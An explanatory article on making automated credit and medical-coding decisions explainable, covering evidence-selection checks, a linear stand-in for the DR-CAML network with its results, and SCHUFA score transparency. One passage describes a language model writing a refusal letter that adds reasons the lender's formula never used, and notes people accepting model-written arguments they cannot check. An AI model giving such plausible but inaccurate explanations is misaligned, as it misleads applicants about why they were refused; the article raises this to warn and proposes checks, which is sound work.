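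A lender can also support the explanation with evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg propose a design in which a text model first makes its decision from the whole text. A second component then selects some of the words, and the system checks that the model makes the same decision from those words alone. Selecting the words can't make the decision less accurate, because the decision comes first. The system presents the selected words as supporting evidence, not as everything the model used.

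This check doesn't stop a company from choosing the most presentable evidence. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with three missed payments and also anyone from a certain district. If an applicant from that district has missed three payments, either fact is enough to refuse her. A letter that mentions only her missed payments passes the check and sounds reasonable, but hides the rule about the district. The lender can prevent this by listing every sufficient reason when there are only a few, or by having someone with no stake in the outcome set the rule for choosing among them.

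Finally, a lender can give the contributions to a language model and ask it to write the letter. Suppose the list contains high credit use and one missed payment, and the language model writes, "Because you use most of your credit and recently missed a payment, we were not confident that you could afford the loan." This is easy to read, but the lender's formula doesn't include when the applicant missed the payment or what she can afford, so sending proof of a high salary wouldn't change its result. SCHUFA, for example, has no data on people's incomes, according to dpa-AFX's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?*.

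Readers are unlikely to notice such additions. In the experiment with exam questions described earlier, people accepted more of a model's answers when each came with a written argument, although they couldn't judge most of the answers themselves. A safer method is to let the language model change only the wording and have software compare every feature, number and direction in the letter with the original list. A lender whose model uses three features could also avoid the problem by writing the sentences in advance.

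### A linear stand-in for a neural network

Some researchers try to keep an opaque model's accuracy and get readable explanations from a second model. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* took this approach with DR-CAML, a neural network with over six million parameters. DR-CAML uses a patient's hospital discharge summary to estimate the probability of each of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes.

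The researchers trained 8,922 linear models, one for each code, to imitate the network's outputs from the words in the summary. Together, these models form the stand-in, which was trained without the correct codes. It has about 50,000 parameters, fewer than six per code on average. To explain a code, the researchers found the four consecutive words with the highest average weight and quoted them with five words on either side.

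On summaries new to the stand-in, its outputs had a correlation of 0.79 with the network's. It scored 0.98 at ranking summaries by whether the network would assign them a code, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But when the researchers turned its outputs into yes-or-no decisions, the F1 score for agreement with the network was only 0.42. They think this is probably because the outputs aren't proper probabilities, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 doesn't suit them.

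They then tested whether the quoted passages were plausible. A clinician had rated passages from other models in an earlier study, and the researchers trained a classifier to predict those ratings. It classified 65 of the stand-in's 99 passages as informative, compared with 48 of the passages that DR-CAML had selected with its own attention weights. But no person rated the new passages, and the classifier matched the clinician's ratings only 67% of the time. Accounting for the classifier's uncertainty, the researchers estimated 39 to 59 informative passages for the stand-in and 34 to 52 for DR-CAML, so the advantage may not be real.

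The passages are faithful to the stand-in, because its weights determine both the passages and its predictions, but they may not be faithful to the network. For example, both models might assign the code for pneumonia to a patient, the stand-in because of the word "antibiotics" and the network because of a description of the X-ray. The researchers suggest checking whether the models agree on a prediction before using the stand-in to explain it. This would catch some bad explanations, but not those where the models agree for different reasons, as in this example.

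They also suggest that a hospital could use the stand-in instead of the network. The explanations would then be faithful to the model making the predictions, but the switch would have a drawback. The table compares both models with an ordinary linear model that the researchers trained on the correct codes.

| Model | Ranking score, averaged over codes | Correct codes among its top eight |
|---|---|---|
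| Neural network | 0.906 | 5.6 |
| Linear stand-in | 0.901 | 3.9 |
| Ordinary linear model | 0.596 | 4.4 |

The stand-in ranks patients for a given code almost as well as the network does, but it is much worse at choosing the most likely codes for a given patient, where even the ordinary linear model beats it. A researcher looking for patients with a particular disease would therefore lose very little accuracy by switching from the network to the stand-in, while someone who assigns codes to one patient at a time would lose a lot.

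CK had a similar problem with Dun & Bradstreet, whose explanation that it weighted the data equally didn't seem to match the assessment that led to her being refused. SCHUFA's new score may create the same problem on a larger scale. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) describes an investigation by two German news organisations, which found that SCHUFA still offers other scores, some of them more complex, including one for mortgages. SCHUFA has rejected the accusation that it is less transparent than it claims, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

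Many companies haven't switched to the new score either. *Neuer Schufa Score*, an article on a German welfare-advice site, reports that soon after the launch, only about a quarter of the companies that had used SCHUFA's old industry-specific scores were receiving the new one, and that the others have until the end of 2028 to switch. A refused applicant can therefore add up her 12 numbers correctly and still be explaining a score that the bank never received, so she should also ask the bank which score it used.
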